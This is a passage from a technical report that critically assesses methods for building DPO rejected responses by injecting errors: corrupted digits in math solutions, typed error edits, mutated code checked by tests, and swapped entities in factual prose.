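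The standard error of an accuracy p on n questions is √(p(1−p)/n), or about 1.4 points on GSM8K, 3 on AQuA and 1.2 on ARC. The standard error of the difference between two independent scores is about 1.4 times larger. The gain over supervised training is 1.8 of these larger standard errors on GSM8K and 1.0 on AQuA, so neither gain is conclusive.

This calculation is too pessimistic because both models answered the same questions, so the standard error of the difference depends on how often only one of them was right. If that happened on a fifth of the questions, the standard error would be about 16 questions on GSM8K, where the lead was 46 (2.8 standard errors), and about 7 on AQuA, where the lead was 11 (1.5 standard errors). The GSM8K gain is probably more than luck with the questions, but the AQuA gain may not be.

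The GSM8K figure of 58.91% is also likely a little too high, because Lahlou and colleagues chose β, the learning rate and the number of DPO passes by their accuracy on the GSM8K test set itself. This favours settings that happened to do well on those questions, and a larger test would not remove the problem. In a later comparison they report 58.30% for what appears to be the same setup, a difference of eight fewer correct answers.

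The paper's table gives DPO's AQuA gain over the untrained model as 4.54 points, but 35.04 minus 31.50 is 3.54. This error also seems to have produced the 14.41% relative gain in the text, which should be 11.2%. More important, three passes of supervised training on GSM8K hurt accuracy on AQuA. After one pass, the supervised model scored 33.46, only four questions behind DPO, which removes much of DPO's apparent advantage.

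Lahlou and colleagues found better support when they repeated the procedure on AQuA's training problems, using the settings that had worked best on GSM8K.

| Falcon2-11B trained on AQuA | GSM8K | AQuA | ARC-Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised training | 54.89 | 31.50 | 75.68 |
| DPO, digit-corrupted copies | 57.70 | 37.40 | 76.88 |

The DPO model answered 15 more questions correctly on AQuA and 37 more on GSM8K than the supervised model. The AQuA result is more persuasive because nobody had tuned the settings on that test. It suggests that an 11-billion-parameter model can learn something about arithmetic word problems from random digits in the rejected answers.

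The researchers tried one to five passes of supervised training on Falcon-7B, an older and smaller model, and chose three based on GSM8K accuracy. This makes it less likely that the DPO run improved only because it made one more pass over the data, though the check was on a different model.

The method was also sensitive to the prompt format. When Lahlou and colleagues put three worked examples before each training prompt, the supervised model improved slightly to 55.95, but the DPO model fell to 50.11, well below the untrained model. They offer no explanation. The test prompts always included worked examples, so one might have expected the change to help.

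### Rejected steps from weaker models

Lahlou and colleagues generated some rejected steps with weaker models, either Gemma-2B or Llama-7B. In an iterative version, they generated the steps with the Falcon model they had already trained with DPO. They then applied the digit rule to all of these steps, in case some were correct.

| Source of the rejected steps | GSM8K | AQuA | ARC-Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
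| Corrupted copy of the correct step | 58.91 | 35.04 | 76.02 |
| Gemma-2B, then random digits | 53.68 | 29.92 | 75.94 |
| Llama-7B, then random digits | 56.10 | 30.71 | 77.05 |
| Trained Falcon2-11B, then random digits | 55.65 | 33.46 | 76.28 |
| Llama-7B with random digits, plus corrupted copies | 56.55 | 32.68 | 77.47 |

The plain copies did best on both mathematical tests. Every row contains random digits and only the words around them differ, so this does not show that random digits work better than natural errors. A corrupted copy keeps the wording of the correct step, so only the digits can separate it from the chosen response. A step by Gemma or Llama also differs in phrasing and length, which gives DPO other ways to lower its loss. The lower scores with Gemma and Llama steps fit the idea that the two responses in a pair should differ as little as possible apart from the intended error.

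Lahlou and colleagues first tried robust DPO, a version of the DPO loss that allows for some wrong labels, but it did not help. They then added the rule that corrupts digits, which improved results and which they call essential.

The weak-model pairs had the higher ARC scores, though this is slim evidence for using them outside mathematics. The best score, 77.70, came from three copies each of the Llama steps and the digit-corrupted steps. It is 1.6 points above the untrained model's score, but it is also the highest of nine DPO variants, and a single ARC score has a standard error of 1.2.

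There is good reason not to rank methods by their AQuA scores in this table. When the researchers paired each correct step with three Gemma steps instead of one, the AQuA score rose by 13 questions, from 29.92 to 35.04, exactly the score of the corrupted copies, while the GSM8K score fell from 53.68 to 51.40.

### A second model and other losses

Lahlou and colleagues repeated some of the experiments with Mistral-7B, which scored 38.51 on GSM8K without further training. All their approaches beat that score, so the method is unlikely to work only for Falcon. However, the gains over the original model include any improvement from the supervised stage.

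They also trained on the digit-corrupted pairs with three alternatives to DPO. IPO (identity preference optimization) replaces the logistic function in the loss with a squared penalty for deviating from a fixed margin. KTO (Kahneman-Tversky optimization) learns from answers individually labelled good or bad, so it doesn't need pairs. ORPO (odds ratio preference optimization) combines supervised and preference training in one stage and uses no reference model.

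| Loss | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|
| DPO | 58.91 |
| IPO | 56.40 |
| ORPO | 55.42 |
| KTO | 54.59 |

DPO's lead of 33 questions over IPO is suggestive, and its lead of 57 over KTO is harder to attribute to luck. The ORPO result is odd because its score is within a hundredth of a point of the supervised model's, a difference of less than one question. ORPO's best learning rate was 10⁻⁸, the lowest the researchers tried and 800 times smaller than DPO's, so the run may barely have changed the model. If so, the result reflects the search for settings more than ORPO itself. The search also gave DPO some advantage over the other methods, because the researchers reused the learning rate and single pass they had chosen for DPO and searched only over each method's own main parameter.

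### Errors chosen by type

Random digits are easy to produce but do not resemble the mistakes models make. In RISE (error-injected self-editing), Xu and colleagues had the model write errors that imitate five types of real mistake. These edits are similar to those in the catalogue above.

They sampled five solutions to each of about 8,900 problems, more than half of them from AQuA's training set. Only about 4,500 problems yielded both a correct and an incorrect solution, and for each of these they paired one with the other to make an ordinary pair. Then they had the model edit every step of the correct solution, with an error type drawn at random each time, and added one or more of the edited steps as further pairs.

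The loss has three parts:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{edit}}+\mathcal{L}_{\text{full}}+\lambda\,\mathbf{1}[\Delta(y_w)<0]\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{NLL}}$$

L_full is the DPO loss on whole solutions. L_edit is the same loss on single steps, with the problem and the preceding correct steps as the prompt. L_NLL is the likelihood term on the chosen response. The factor before it is 1 when the chosen response has become less likely than under the reference model and 0 otherwise, so the term acts only once likelihood displacement has begun.

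The 7- and 8-billion-parameter models used β = 0.4 and λ = 0.05. If the likelihood term sums log-probabilities over tokens, as DPO does, its weight on the chosen response is 0.05, compared with 0.2 for the DPO term at the start of training. The DPO weight shrinks as the margin grows and drops below 0.05 at a margin of about 4.9. The likelihood term is therefore a mild correction early in training, but it outweighs the DPO term later if the chosen response is still losing probability.

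| Model | GSM8K | MATH | AQuA | SVAMP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 85.4 → 88.4 | 52.2 → 59.9 | 66.5 → 69.7 | 89.3 → 91.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 84.0 → 87.9 | 48.3 → 51.0 | 55.9 → 61.4 | 85.7 → 87.5 |
| Qwen2-72B | 93.1 → 94.0 | 68.8 → 69.8 | 78.3 → 79.1 | 93.1 → 93.8 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 94.9 → 95.1 | 65.0 → 66.1 | 77.1 → 77.7 | 93.0 → 93.3 |

SVAMP is another set of simple word problems, and the only test in the table unrelated to the training data. The abstract gives a gain of 7.9 points on MATH for Qwen2-7B, but the scores in the table, 52.2 and 59.9, differ by 7.7. With 5,000 test problems, the standard error on MATH is about 0.7 points, so chance is very unlikely to explain an improvement of this size. It is harder to tell how much of the improvement comes from the injected errors.

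Xu and colleagues removed one ingredient at a time.

| Training | Qwen2-7B GSM8K | Qwen2-7B MATH | Llama-3.1-8B GSM8K | Llama-3.1-8B MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.4 | 52.2 | 84.0 | 48.3 |
| Sampled solutions only | 88.3 | 58.2 | 86.8 | 49.9 |
| Edited steps only | 88.0 | 58.1 | 86.6 | 50.3 |
| Both | 88.4 | 59.9 | 87.9 | 51.0 |
| Both, without the likelihood term | 88.2 | 59.4 | 87.4 | 50.7 |

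DPO on sampled solutions alone produced 6.0 points of Qwen2-7B's 7.7-point gain. Adding the edited steps produced the other 1.7 points, or 85 problems. On GSM8K, the edited steps added 0.1 points, or one or two questions. Llama gained 1.1 points on each test.

Edited steps alone did about as well as sampled solutions alone. In both cases, the chosen responses came from the model's own correct solutions. The similar results could mean that injected errors work about as well as sampled ones, or that training on the correct solutions is what helps and the kind of error in the rejected responses hardly matters. Supervised training on those correct solutions, with no rejected responses, would help distinguish the two explanations.

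Removing the likelihood term lowered accuracy by 0.2 to 0.5 points, which could be due to chance in each comparison. Either displacement was mild in these runs or it did little harm to accuracy. The low learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷ may have helped, and so may the sampled pairs, whose responses are much less alike.

The gains were also smaller on larger models. The two with 70 and 72 billion parameters gained about one point on MATH and less than one on GSM8K, where they already scored above 93%. On Odyssey-MATH, a test of 387 competition-level problems, Qwen2-72B rose from 45.7 to 49.4, but Llama-3.1-70B fell from 60.4 to 58.9. Neither model solved more of the 30 problems from AIME 2024, a competition for strong high-school students. Xu and colleagues attribute those failures to something deeper than calculation slips. These are early results from models released in 2024, and they give little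 reason to expect large gains on stronger models.

### Which errors to inject, and which ones went away

If models mostly make calculation errors, it seems sensible to inject mostly calculation errors. Xu and colleagues tested this by using one type of error in most of the edited steps and other types in the few where the main one did not fit.

| Injected errors | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| Random mix | 88.4 | 59.9 |
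| Mostly wrong calculations | 88.2 | 59.0 |
| Mostly wrong substitutions | 88.1 | 58.6 |
| Mostly omitted terms | 87.8 | 58.7 |
| No edited steps | 88.3 | 58.2 |

The random mix did best on both tests. On MATH, it beat the mix dominated by calculation errors by 0.9 points and the other two specialized mixes by 1.2 to 1.3. The specialized mixes differ so little from each other that their ranking isn't very meaningful. Training on a set dominated by one type of error added at most 0.8 points over training without edited steps. These results modestly support using several corruption rules instead of perfecting one.

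To test whether the injected errors reduced the same kinds of error in the model's own work, the researchers gave GPT-4o the model's MATH solutions with the reference answers and had it identify the first error in each solution and its type. They checked 50 of the results by hand and agreed with 46. Before training, calculation errors made up about 60% of Qwen2-7B's mistakes, and the five targeted types together made up about 75%.

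After RISE, the model made fewer errors of the targeted types than after plain DPO. The difference was clearest for wrong substitutions and omitted terms, which only RISE reduced. This is the study's most direct sign that injecting a type of error teaches a model to avoid it. However, GPT-4o got 8% of the checked labels wrong, and mislabelling alone could noticeably change the count for a category that makes up a small share of all errors.

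Other errors, mainly misunderstandings of the problem or of a concept, became more frequent after both kinds of preference training, though the increase was slightly smaller with RISE. The training may have made the models worse at understanding problems, but the counting method could also explain the increase on its own, because GPT-4o recorded only the first error in each solution. If a solution contained a miscalculation and later a misused concept, fixing only the miscalculation would move the solution from the calculation errors to the other errors.

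One of the paper's examples shows a natural error by the untrained Qwen2-7B, which was asked for the maximum of 4(x + 7)(2 − x). The correct answer is 81. The model expanded the product as if the second bracket were x − 2, which reversed every sign. It then differentiated the reversed expression, substituted into it and got −81, even though its solution described the curve as opening upwards and therefore having a minimum. A SWAP rule could turn 2 − x into x − 2, but a program would have to redo all the later algebra to produce a solution like this one.

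### Sampling the wrong steps instead

Step-Controlled DPO gets consistent errors of this kind by letting the model continue a truncated correct solution at a high temperature until it reaches a wrong answer. Lu and colleagues applied the loss only to the text after the cut, but this makes no difference in DPO because the shared steps would cancel anyway. The benefit must come from the pairs, in which the right and wrong solutions agree up to a known point.

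They mixed these pairs with ordinary sampled ones and compared the result with DPO on the same number of ordinary pairs.

| Starting model | GSM8K, ordinary pairs | GSM8K, step-controlled | MATH, ordinary pairs | MATH, step-controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, trained by Lu and colleagues | 79.0 | 80.1 | 45.7 | 47.7 |
| MetaMath-Mistral-7B | 81.4 | 81.7 | 29.0 | 29.3 |
| MathCoder-Mistral-7B | 78.3 | 80.4 | 41.1 | 43.3 |
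| InternLM2-20B | 88.2 | 88.5 | 57.5 | 58.1 |

All eight differences favour step control, by between 0.3 and 2.2 points. Most are too small to mean much alone, but their consistent direction is some evidence of a real effect. The MathCoder row somewhat overstates the method's advantage, because the larger set of ordinary pairs used for comparison did worse than a smaller one, which reached 79.2 on GSM8K and 42.9 on MATH.

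Xu and colleagues list MATH scores of 47.7 for Step-Controlled DPO and 59.9 for RISE. The difference is weak evidence about injected versus sampled errors, because the Step-Controlled DPO model started from Mistral-7B and the RISE model from Qwen2-7B, which scored 52.2 before any of this training. A fair comparison would use the same starting model and correct solutions, and vary only whether the rejected solutions came from random digit changes, typed edits or sampled continuations.

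Sampling can produce errors that are hard to write as a rule. In one GSM8K solution that Lu and colleagues show, the model turns "4 less than a dozen" into 4 × (12 − 4). They compared how training with Step-Controlled DPO and with plain DPO changed the probability of each token in that solution. Only the changes from Step-Controlled DPO singled out the mistaken expression. The example is hand-picked, but no rule for changing digits would have produced this error, because the arithmetic is correct.

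## Injected bugs in code

Corruption rules are better suited to code than to written mathematics. A parser can determine a program's exact structure, so the rules don't have to rely on surface patterns in the text. Researchers can also run the corrupted program to check whether it is wrong.

Software engineers have put bugs in programs on purpose since the 1970s, originally to check how good their tests were. In mutation testing, a tool makes many copies of a program, called mutants, with one small change in each, then runs the program's tests on every copy. Each kind of change is called a mutation operator. If the tests pass on many mutants, they would probably miss real bugs too.

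### Mutation operators

A parser turns a program into a syntax tree, in which each statement, operator, variable and constant is a node. For the condition `x > best`, the tree has a comparison node with `x` and `best` below it. A mutation operator finds a node of the right kind, changes it and turns the tree back into text, whereas a plain search and replace might also change a ">" inside a quoted message. The tool should also print the correct solution from its tree, because printing often loses comments and unusual spacing, and their absence would otherwise show which response is the rejected one.

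| Operator | Correct | Mutant |
|---|---|---|
| Changed comparison | `if age >= 18` | `if age > 18` |
| Changed arithmetic | `price * count` | `price + count` |
| Off-by-one constant | `range(1, n)` | `range(2, n)` |
| Wrong variable | `return total` | `return count` |
| Swapped arguments | `divide(total, n)` | `divide(n, total)` |
| Deleted statement | `total = 0; count = 0` | `total = 0` |

In *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness*, Ribeiro, Abdulsattar and colleagues (2026) applied 20 operators to the solutions of two sets of Python problems, HumanEval and BigCodeBench. The 1,140 tasks in BigCodeBench call external libraries. Their tool also infers the types of values, so it won't, for example, change a plus to a minus between two strings, because the program would crash at once instead of giving a plausible wrong result.

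Injected bugs in code also avoid much of the trouble that local errors cause in mathematics. In the problem about Natalia's clips, a wrong number in one line contradicted the correct numbers in the lines below. Later lines of a program mostly refer to variables by name, so they stay consistent with the changed line, and the error affects later values only when the program runs. The shared text after the edit should therefore be about equally likely in both responses, so DPO should penalize it less in the rejected one.

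### One function and two operators

This function returns the largest number in a list:

```python
def largest(xs):
    best = xs[0]
    for x in xs:
        if x > best:
            best = x
    return best
```

Two operators apply easily to this code. One changes the comparison in the fourth line, and the other changes the constant 0 in the second line. The table gives the results on three test lists of whole numbers.

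| Version | [3, 7, 5] | [4, 4, 2] | [6] |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 7 | 4 | 6 |
| `x > best` becomes `x < best` | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| `x > best` becomes `x >= best` | 7 | 4 | 6 |
| `xs[0]` becomes `xs[1]` | 7 | 4 | crash |
| `xs[0]` becomes `xs[-1]` | 7 | 4 | 6 |

The mutant with `<` returns the smallest number and fails the first test, so the test is said to "kill" the mutant. This mutant makes a good rejected response, and the DPO loss compares ">" with "<" after "if x", where someone writing the function could make a mistake.

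The mutant with `>=` is an equivalent mutant. It differs from the original only when `x` equals `best`, and then it replaces a number with the same number, so both versions return the same result for any list of whole numbers. Using it as a rejected response would teach the model to prefer strict comparisons for no reason. The mutant with `xs[-1]`, which starts from the last element, is equivalent too, because the loop still goes through the whole list.

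Starting from `xs[1]` is a real bug, but it only matters for a list with one element. Without the third test, it would look like the two equivalent mutants.

### How tests check the label

If the original program passes a test and the mutant fails it, the two behave differently, and the mutant is wrong on that input as long as the test is right. So a pipeline can discard every mutant that passes all the tests. This removes all the equivalent mutants without the pipeline having to identify them, which no program can do reliably in general. Ribeiro and colleagues filtered their mutants this way and still had 27,928 for BigCodeBench and 4,566 for HumanEval. The tests need a time limit because deleting the line that advances a counter can make a loop run forever.

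With this filter, weak tests do little harm to the rejected labels, but they cause the pipeline to discard subtle bugs, such as `xs[1]` when no test uses a one-element list, and keep the obvious ones.

Weak tests do more damage when they decide which program is the chosen response. The `xs[1]` version passes the first two tests, so a pipeline with only those tests could start from it as the "correct" program. A mutation that changes the 1 back to 0 would then repair the function, and a pipeline that labels every mutant as rejected would train the model to prefer the buggy program to the repaired one.

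Tests can also be wrong or too strict. Some require a list in a particular order when the task allows any. A test writer may have copied the expected outputs from a faulty reference solution. In both cases, a correct mutant can fail. These errors seem easier to find and fix than errors in judging essays, since anyone can rerun the test and inspect the input on which the two programs differ. However, ordinary unit tests don't measure other qualities of good code, such as speed and readability.

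A failed test also doesn't show that the bug is realistic, because a mutant that crashes on every input fails just as one with a boundary error does.

### Training bug detectors on random mutants

Several years before DPO appeared, researchers were training neural networks on mutants to detect real bugs. These detectors read code without running it and estimate whether it contains a bug, and often where. They judge code instead of writing it, so their results are only indirect evidence about preference training, but the results show how well training on injected bugs transfers to real ones.

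Training a bug detector takes many examples of buggy code, but labelled real bugs are scarce. For DeepBugs (2018), Pradel and Sen therefore assumed that ordinary JavaScript code was correct and created buggy examples by swapping function arguments or changing operators and operands. Researchers trained later detectors on code in which they had replaced one variable with another from the same function.

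Richter and Wehrheim (2021), in *DeepMutants*, tested how much the choice of replacement operator matters. They trained a simplified version of DeepBugs on over two million Java examples. In one training set, any operator could replace any other, while the second followed the stricter practice of mutation testing, where comparisons replace only comparisons and arithmetic signs replace only arithmetic signs. The real test examples came from 284 operator bugs and their fixes, so guessing would score about 50%.

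| Trained on | Accuracy on unrestricted mutants | Accuracy on same-kind mutants | Accuracy on real bugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted replacements | 89.0 | 66.5 | 53.9 |
| Same-kind replacements | 70.2 | 73.4 | 59.7 |

The first detector does very well on its own mutants but barely better than chance on real bugs. Many of those mutants were probably easy to detect because they put an operator where no programmer would. The stricter mutation operators produced a harder training set and a better detector, but the gain of under six points is only suggestive because the test was so small.

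### Making the mutants more realistic

One way to get realistic bugs is to learn them from repairs. In *Learning How to Mutate Source Code from Bug-Fixes*, Tufano, Watson and colleagues (2018) collected about 787,000 changes from public Java projects whose descriptions mentioned fixing a bug. They checked 384 descriptions by hand and found that 97% referred to bug fixes. They then trained a translation network to turn repaired methods back into buggy ones. They replaced most names with placeholders such as VAR_1 to keep the vocabulary small, and used only methods of up to 50 tokens.

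The network reproduced the original bug exactly in 17% to 21% of methods it had not seen. Networks trained on clusters of similar fixes did so in 9% to 45% of cases, depending on the cluster. These rates are high given that the network had to choose both where to make a change and what to change. But the two general networks returned the method unchanged in 31% and 27% of cases, and the rate of exact matches fell to about 6% on methods of 50 to 100 tokens. Judges read 430 mutants from the clustered networks and agreed that the behaviour had changed in all but one. Tufano and colleagues did not train a detector on the mutants, so these results are evidence that the mutants resemble real bugs, but they don't show whether the mutants are useful for training.

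In their data, 72% of the fixes made the code longer, typically by adding a check for an exceptional case, while 20% left its length unchanged. Real bugs therefore often come from code the programmer left out. Hand-written rules can reproduce such bugs by deleting a statement or a condition, but not by swapping one symbol for another.

Richter and Wehrheim's context-aware operator hides one token of the program and has a small language model predict what belongs there. The operator rules out the original token and draws a replacement from the other predictions, so likely mistakes come up more often than absurd ones. For one real bug where a programmer had used the wrong variable, Richter and Wehrheim estimate that a random operator would have picked that variable less than 15% of the time. By this report's definitions, these are model-written errors, as are those of Tufano and colleagues,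 but a rule still decides what kind of token to replace.

The table shows how often the detectors pointed to the exact location of a bug. The first column of results is for injected wrong variables, and the other two are for real bugs, 118 with wrong variables and 171 with wrong operators.

| Training mutants | Injected wrong variables | Real wrong variables | Real wrong operators |
|---|---|---|---|
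| Fixed operators | 85.1 | 18.5 | 35.6 |
| Context-aware | 48.5 | 32.5 | 43.3 |
| Context-aware, then fixed operators | 85.1 | 24.5 | 48.2 |

For wrong variables, the detector trained only on context-aware mutants did far worse on injected bugs but found about 17 more of the real ones. Further training on the fixed operators restored the score on injected bugs but lost part of the gain on real ones. The score on held-out mutants can therefore be a poor measure of progress, since here it rose while the detector found fewer real bugs. For wrong operators, the further training helped.

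Context did not help with every kind of bug. In 839 real cases where code called the wrong function, no detector located more than 11% of the bugs, and the one that located the most was an older type of network trained on random mutants.

### Adding real bug fixes

Richter and Wehrheim also tried using real bugs directly, in *Can we learn from developer mistakes?* (2022). Their system, RealiT, trains first on mutants of more than 360,000 Python functions, with up to 100 mutants each, and then on 33,000 real fixes. Each bug is a single-token mistake, such as a wrong variable, a wrong operator, a missing "not" or a wrong constant. The test set has 2,028 real bugs, and RealiT has to locate each one and supply the right fix.

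| Training | Real bugs located and repaired | Mutants located and repaired | False alarms on ordinary code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real fixes only | 12.7 | 2.4 | 19.3 |
| Mutants only | 25.1 | 77.4 | 33.4 |
| Mutants, then new mutants of the repaired functions | 27.7 | 79.0 | 27.7 |
| Mutants, then real fixes | 39.0 | 67.1 | 29.5 |

Mutants alone did twice as well as real fixes alone, probably because 33,000 real examples were too few to train the network from scratch. Combining the two did much better than using either alone. With 2,028 bugs, these differences are far too large to be due to chance.

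The third row is a control. Code that once had a bug may differ from other code, for example by being more complicated, and a detector could benefit just from training on it. To test this, the researchers injected ordinary mutations into the repaired functions. This added 2.6 points, whereas the real bugs added 13.9, so most of the benefit must come from the bugs themselves rather than the code around them.

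Training on real fixes improved the detector more at finding bugs than at repairing them. The share of bugs it located rose from 30.9% to 44.2%, while its accuracy at choosing the replacement once the location was known rose from 65.5% to 73.5%. This makes sense, because a detector can learn a good deal from random mutations about which token belongs in a given place, but nothing about where programmers tend to make mistakes.

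The detector trained only on mutants raised a false alarm on a third of ordinary functions (last column). Richter suggests that some mutants may have been equivalent to the original code. For example, replacing "<=" with "!=" sometimes left the behaviour unchanged, so the detector learned to flag harmless code. The mutants were not filtered with tests. A DPO model trained on unfiltered mutants could similarly learn to avoid correct code.

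*On Distribution Shift in Learning-based Bug Detectors* (He, Beurer-Kellner and Vechev, 2022) similarly reports that detectors with over 90% accuracy on test sets can have under 10% precision on real software, so fewer than one warning in ten is right. It attributes this to a mismatch between synthetic and real bugs. Its remedy is also to train on synthetic bugs first and real ones second, which it reports worked well on three types of bug.

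Part of such a drop would happen even if the synthetic bugs were perfectly realistic. Suppose one function in 100 has a bug, and a detector correctly classifies 90% of buggy functions and 90% of correct ones. In 10,000 functions, it flags 90 of the 100 buggy functions and 990 of the 9,900 correct ones, so its precision is 8.3%. Preference training doesn't have this problem, because every pair has one better and one worse response, but it is still affected by the difference between injected and real bugs.

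### Matching the bugs that students write

Another option is to keep simple operators but use each as often as the corresponding mistake occurs. *What Bugs Do Prolog Students Write?* (Brancas, Carreira and colleagues, 2026) did this for Prolog, a language whose programs consist of logical facts and rules. The researchers collected 7,201 submissions from 265 students and classified the bugs in 200 of them by hand. Missing pieces were the most common problem, at 37.5%, followed by wrong arguments at 20.5%. That agrees with the Java fixes, although many of the missing pieces were work the students had not done yet, and the researchers left most of those out.

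Their tool, LogMorph, picks an operator at random, weighted by these frequencies, applies it, and keeps the mutant only if it loads and fails a test. In one example, the tool swaps the arguments of `member(X, T)`, which checks whether X is in the list T, to give `member(T, X)`. Across 16,000 mutants, most categories of bug were within two percentage points of their share among the students.

The test filter caused the largest discrepancy. Bugs involving the cut, a Prolog command that stops the search for further solutions, made up 6.93% of student bugs but only 1.30% of the mutants, because the available tests often passed with or without the cut. The filter also makes mistakes that nearly always break a program too common, so Brancas and colleagues had to lower the weights for wrong variables and wrong arguments. A pipeline should therefore measure the mix of bugs after filtering.

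Injected bugs can have the right mix of categories and still be unrealistic. When an operator needed new code, a program synthesizer sometimes supplied conditions such as `[] < V0`, which compares an empty list with an undefined variable. This is legal Prolog, but no student would write it. The researchers did not train a model on the mutants, so it is unclear how much the better match would help in training.

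### Mutants compared with failed attempts

Ribeiro and colleagues compared mutants with models' own failed attempts by examining existing models, without training them. They looked for a direction in a model's hidden vectors that separates correct programs from incorrect ones. In the main version of the method, they find this direction by subtracting the average vector of the incorrect programs from the average vector of the correct ones. They then score a new program by how far its vector points in that direction.

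They expected mutants to give a cleaner direction because a mutant differs from the reference solution only in the bug, while a failed attempt may also differ in its algorithm, variable names and layout. They tested this with four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. Directions built from mutants separated new solutions from their mutants with 83.3% accuracy on BigCodeBench and 71.6% on HumanEval. The harder test was to pick the correct program out of four candidates, where guessing scores 25%.

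| Programs used to find the direction | BigCodeBench | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|
| Solutions and failed attempts | 56.7 | 52.8 |
| Solutions and mutants | 19.6 | 47.6 |
| Solutions, mutants and rewritten mutants | 19.0 | 48.5 |

On BigCodeBench, the mutant direction did worse than guessing. About 13 points of the gap between it and the other direction came from the choice of model layer, since the layer that best separates mutants ranks candidates poorly. Even with the best layer for each, the mutant direction scored 36.8% and the other 61.6%. On HumanEval, the loss was small.

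To control for naming and length, the researchers had a larger model rewrite each mutant without changing its behaviour, and kept the new version only if it failed in the same way as before. The results barely changed, so they conclude that surface features were not the cause. However, they rewrote only the buggy programs, so the rewriting itself could reveal which programs were buggy. Rewriting the correct solutions as well would have been a fairer test.

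The comparison may also make the failed attempts look better than they are. In those pairs, the correct program was always the benchmark's own solution and the incorrect one came from a model. The direction could therefore partly reflect who wrote the code, which would help in the harder test if the correct candidate there was also the benchmark's solution. A direction from a task set written entirely by models scored 21.5% on BigCodeBench, which is consistent with this explanation but doesn't prove it. The safest conclusion is that telling a program from its own mutant can be a different skill from judging independent programs.

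### Preference training with mutated code

*RAPO-Sol* (2026) applies the idea to preference training for Solidity, a language for programs that run on a blockchain. Its rejected responses are code altered at places that matter for security, such as access control, input validation and calls to outside programs. For example, a rule could delete the line that lets only the owner withdraw money. This targets expensive mistakes instead of spreading changes evenly over the code.

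According to the paper, rejected code gives a weak signal if it differs from the correct code only in style, and a trivial one if it is too heavily corrupted. The claim about heavy corruption fits the fact that the DPO loss saturates quickly when many tokens differ. The claim about style holds only when the goal is to teach correctness, since DPO can also learn differences in style.

Other work gets its pairs from programs that models write. *DSTC* (2024) trains on preferences using only self-generated code and tests, and *Focused-DPO* (2025) concentrates the training on error-prone points in the code.

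An injected bug can cause the same wrong behaviour as a mistake a model makes on its own. One HumanEval task is to add up the odd numbers at even positions in a list. The one-line reference solution selects them with the condition `idx%2==0 and x%2==1`. In an example from Ribeiro and colleagues, a model instead wrote a loop that started at position 1, so it added up the odd numbers at odd positions. Changing the reference's `idx%2==0` to `idx%2==1` has the same effect.

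The two rejected programs are equally wrong, but a model trained with DPO would learn different things from them. With the mutant, the loss compares 0 with 1 after `idx%2==`, so the model learns the right choice at that point and almost nothing else. A model that tends to write loops may never reach that point, and the pair would do little to stop it from starting the loop at 1. With the model's own attempt, the loss lowers the probability of that faulty loop. But the chosen and rejected programs differ from the first line, so the loss can also fall if the model learns to prefer one-line solutions to loops.

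A pipeline could avoid this trade-off by mutating the model's own correct programs. If the model has written a correct loop that starts at 0, changing the 0 to 1 gives a pair in the model's own style, and the rejected program contains an error the model is likely to make. This only works on problems the model sometimes solves, and someone still has to know that the model tends to get the starting position wrong.

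A fair experiment would use the same prompts and correct programs, vary only the rejected responses, and evaluate the trained models on new problems with strong tests. It should also include a mixture of sampled and edited programs, since Xu and colleagues got their best results in mathematics by combining sampled solutions with edited steps.

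## Swapped names, numbers and facts in prose answers

A corrupted paragraph about history can't be tested by running it, as a mutated program can. A script that corrupts prose has to find the words that state a fact and change them while keeping the sentence grammatical. The usual method, typed substitution, replaces a name, date, quantity or relation with another of the same type.

Take this answer to the question "Who discovered penicillin?":

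> Alexander Fleming discovered penicillin in 1928. Fleming made the discovery at St Mary's Hospital in London. In 1945, Fleming shared a Nobel Prize with Howard Florey and Ernst Chain.

### Finding and changing a fact

A named-entity recognizer marks the people, places, organizations and dates in a text. The program then replaces one of them with another of the same type. Other rules use a list of verbs or the grammar of the sentence.

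| Edit | Correct | Corrupted |
|---|---|---|
| Name | Fleming made the discovery | Lister made the discovery |
| Date | in 1928 | in 1931 |
| Quantity | a $12.6 million debt | a $3.45 million debt |
| Relation | Fleming discovered penicillin | Fleming patented penicillin |
| Negation | Fleming shared a Nobel Prize | Fleming did not share a Nobel Prize |
| Exchanged roles | The manager contacted the client | The client contacted the manager |

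Simple rules miss many sentences. *Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization* (Kryściński, McCann and colleagues, 2019) negates a sentence by adding "not" after an auxiliary verb such as "was", or by removing an existing "not". This rule would skip the penicillin answer, which has no auxiliary verbs. Medical reports often express negation with words such as "no" or "without". *Beyond Fluency* (2026) removes these words from spine reports, using hand-written replacement phrases where removal alone would break the grammar.

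*Fact over Fiction* (Obeysekara and Jayatilleke, 2026) exchanges roles by using a parser to find the subject and object of the same verb. It leaves pronouns alone, because "he called her" would become "her called he". The rule would still turn the first sentence about Fleming into "Penicillin discovered Alexander Fleming", which anyone can reject without knowing medical history. Requiring the subject and object to have the same type would prevent this but leave even fewer sentences to edit. In the paper's corpus of 45,000 translations, role exchange was the starting edit in only 895, compared with 12,718 for replacing a word with its opposite.

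### One mention or all of them

Fleming's name occurs three times, so the program can change one mention or all three.

| Original | One mention changed | All mentions changed |
|---|---|---|
| Alexander Fleming discovered penicillin in 1928. | Alexander Fleming discovered penicillin in 1928. | Joseph Lister discovered penicillin in 1928. |
| Fleming made the discovery at St Mary's Hospital in London. | Lister made the discovery at St Mary's Hospital in London. | Lister made the discovery at St Mary's Hospital in London. |
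| In 1945, Fleming shared a Nobel Prize with Howard Florey and Ernst Chain. | In 1945, Fleming shared a Nobel Prize with Howard Florey and Ernst Chain. | In 1945, Lister shared a Nobel Prize with Howard Florey and Ernst Chain. |

The version with one changed mention contradicts itself, which a reader can see without having heard of penicillin. The version with three changed mentions is consistent but false, so to reject it a reader has to know who discovered penicillin, or perhaps that Lister died in 1912.

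DPO also trains different skills with the two versions, because the text before the first difference cancels out of the loss. When only the second mention changes, the loss compares "Fleming" with "Lister" after a sentence that has already named Fleming as the discoverer. The model only has to copy the name, which it can probably do already, and a pair about an invented scientist would train the same skill. When all mentions change, the responses differ from the first word, so the loss compares the two names as answers to the question and trains the model to recall the fact.

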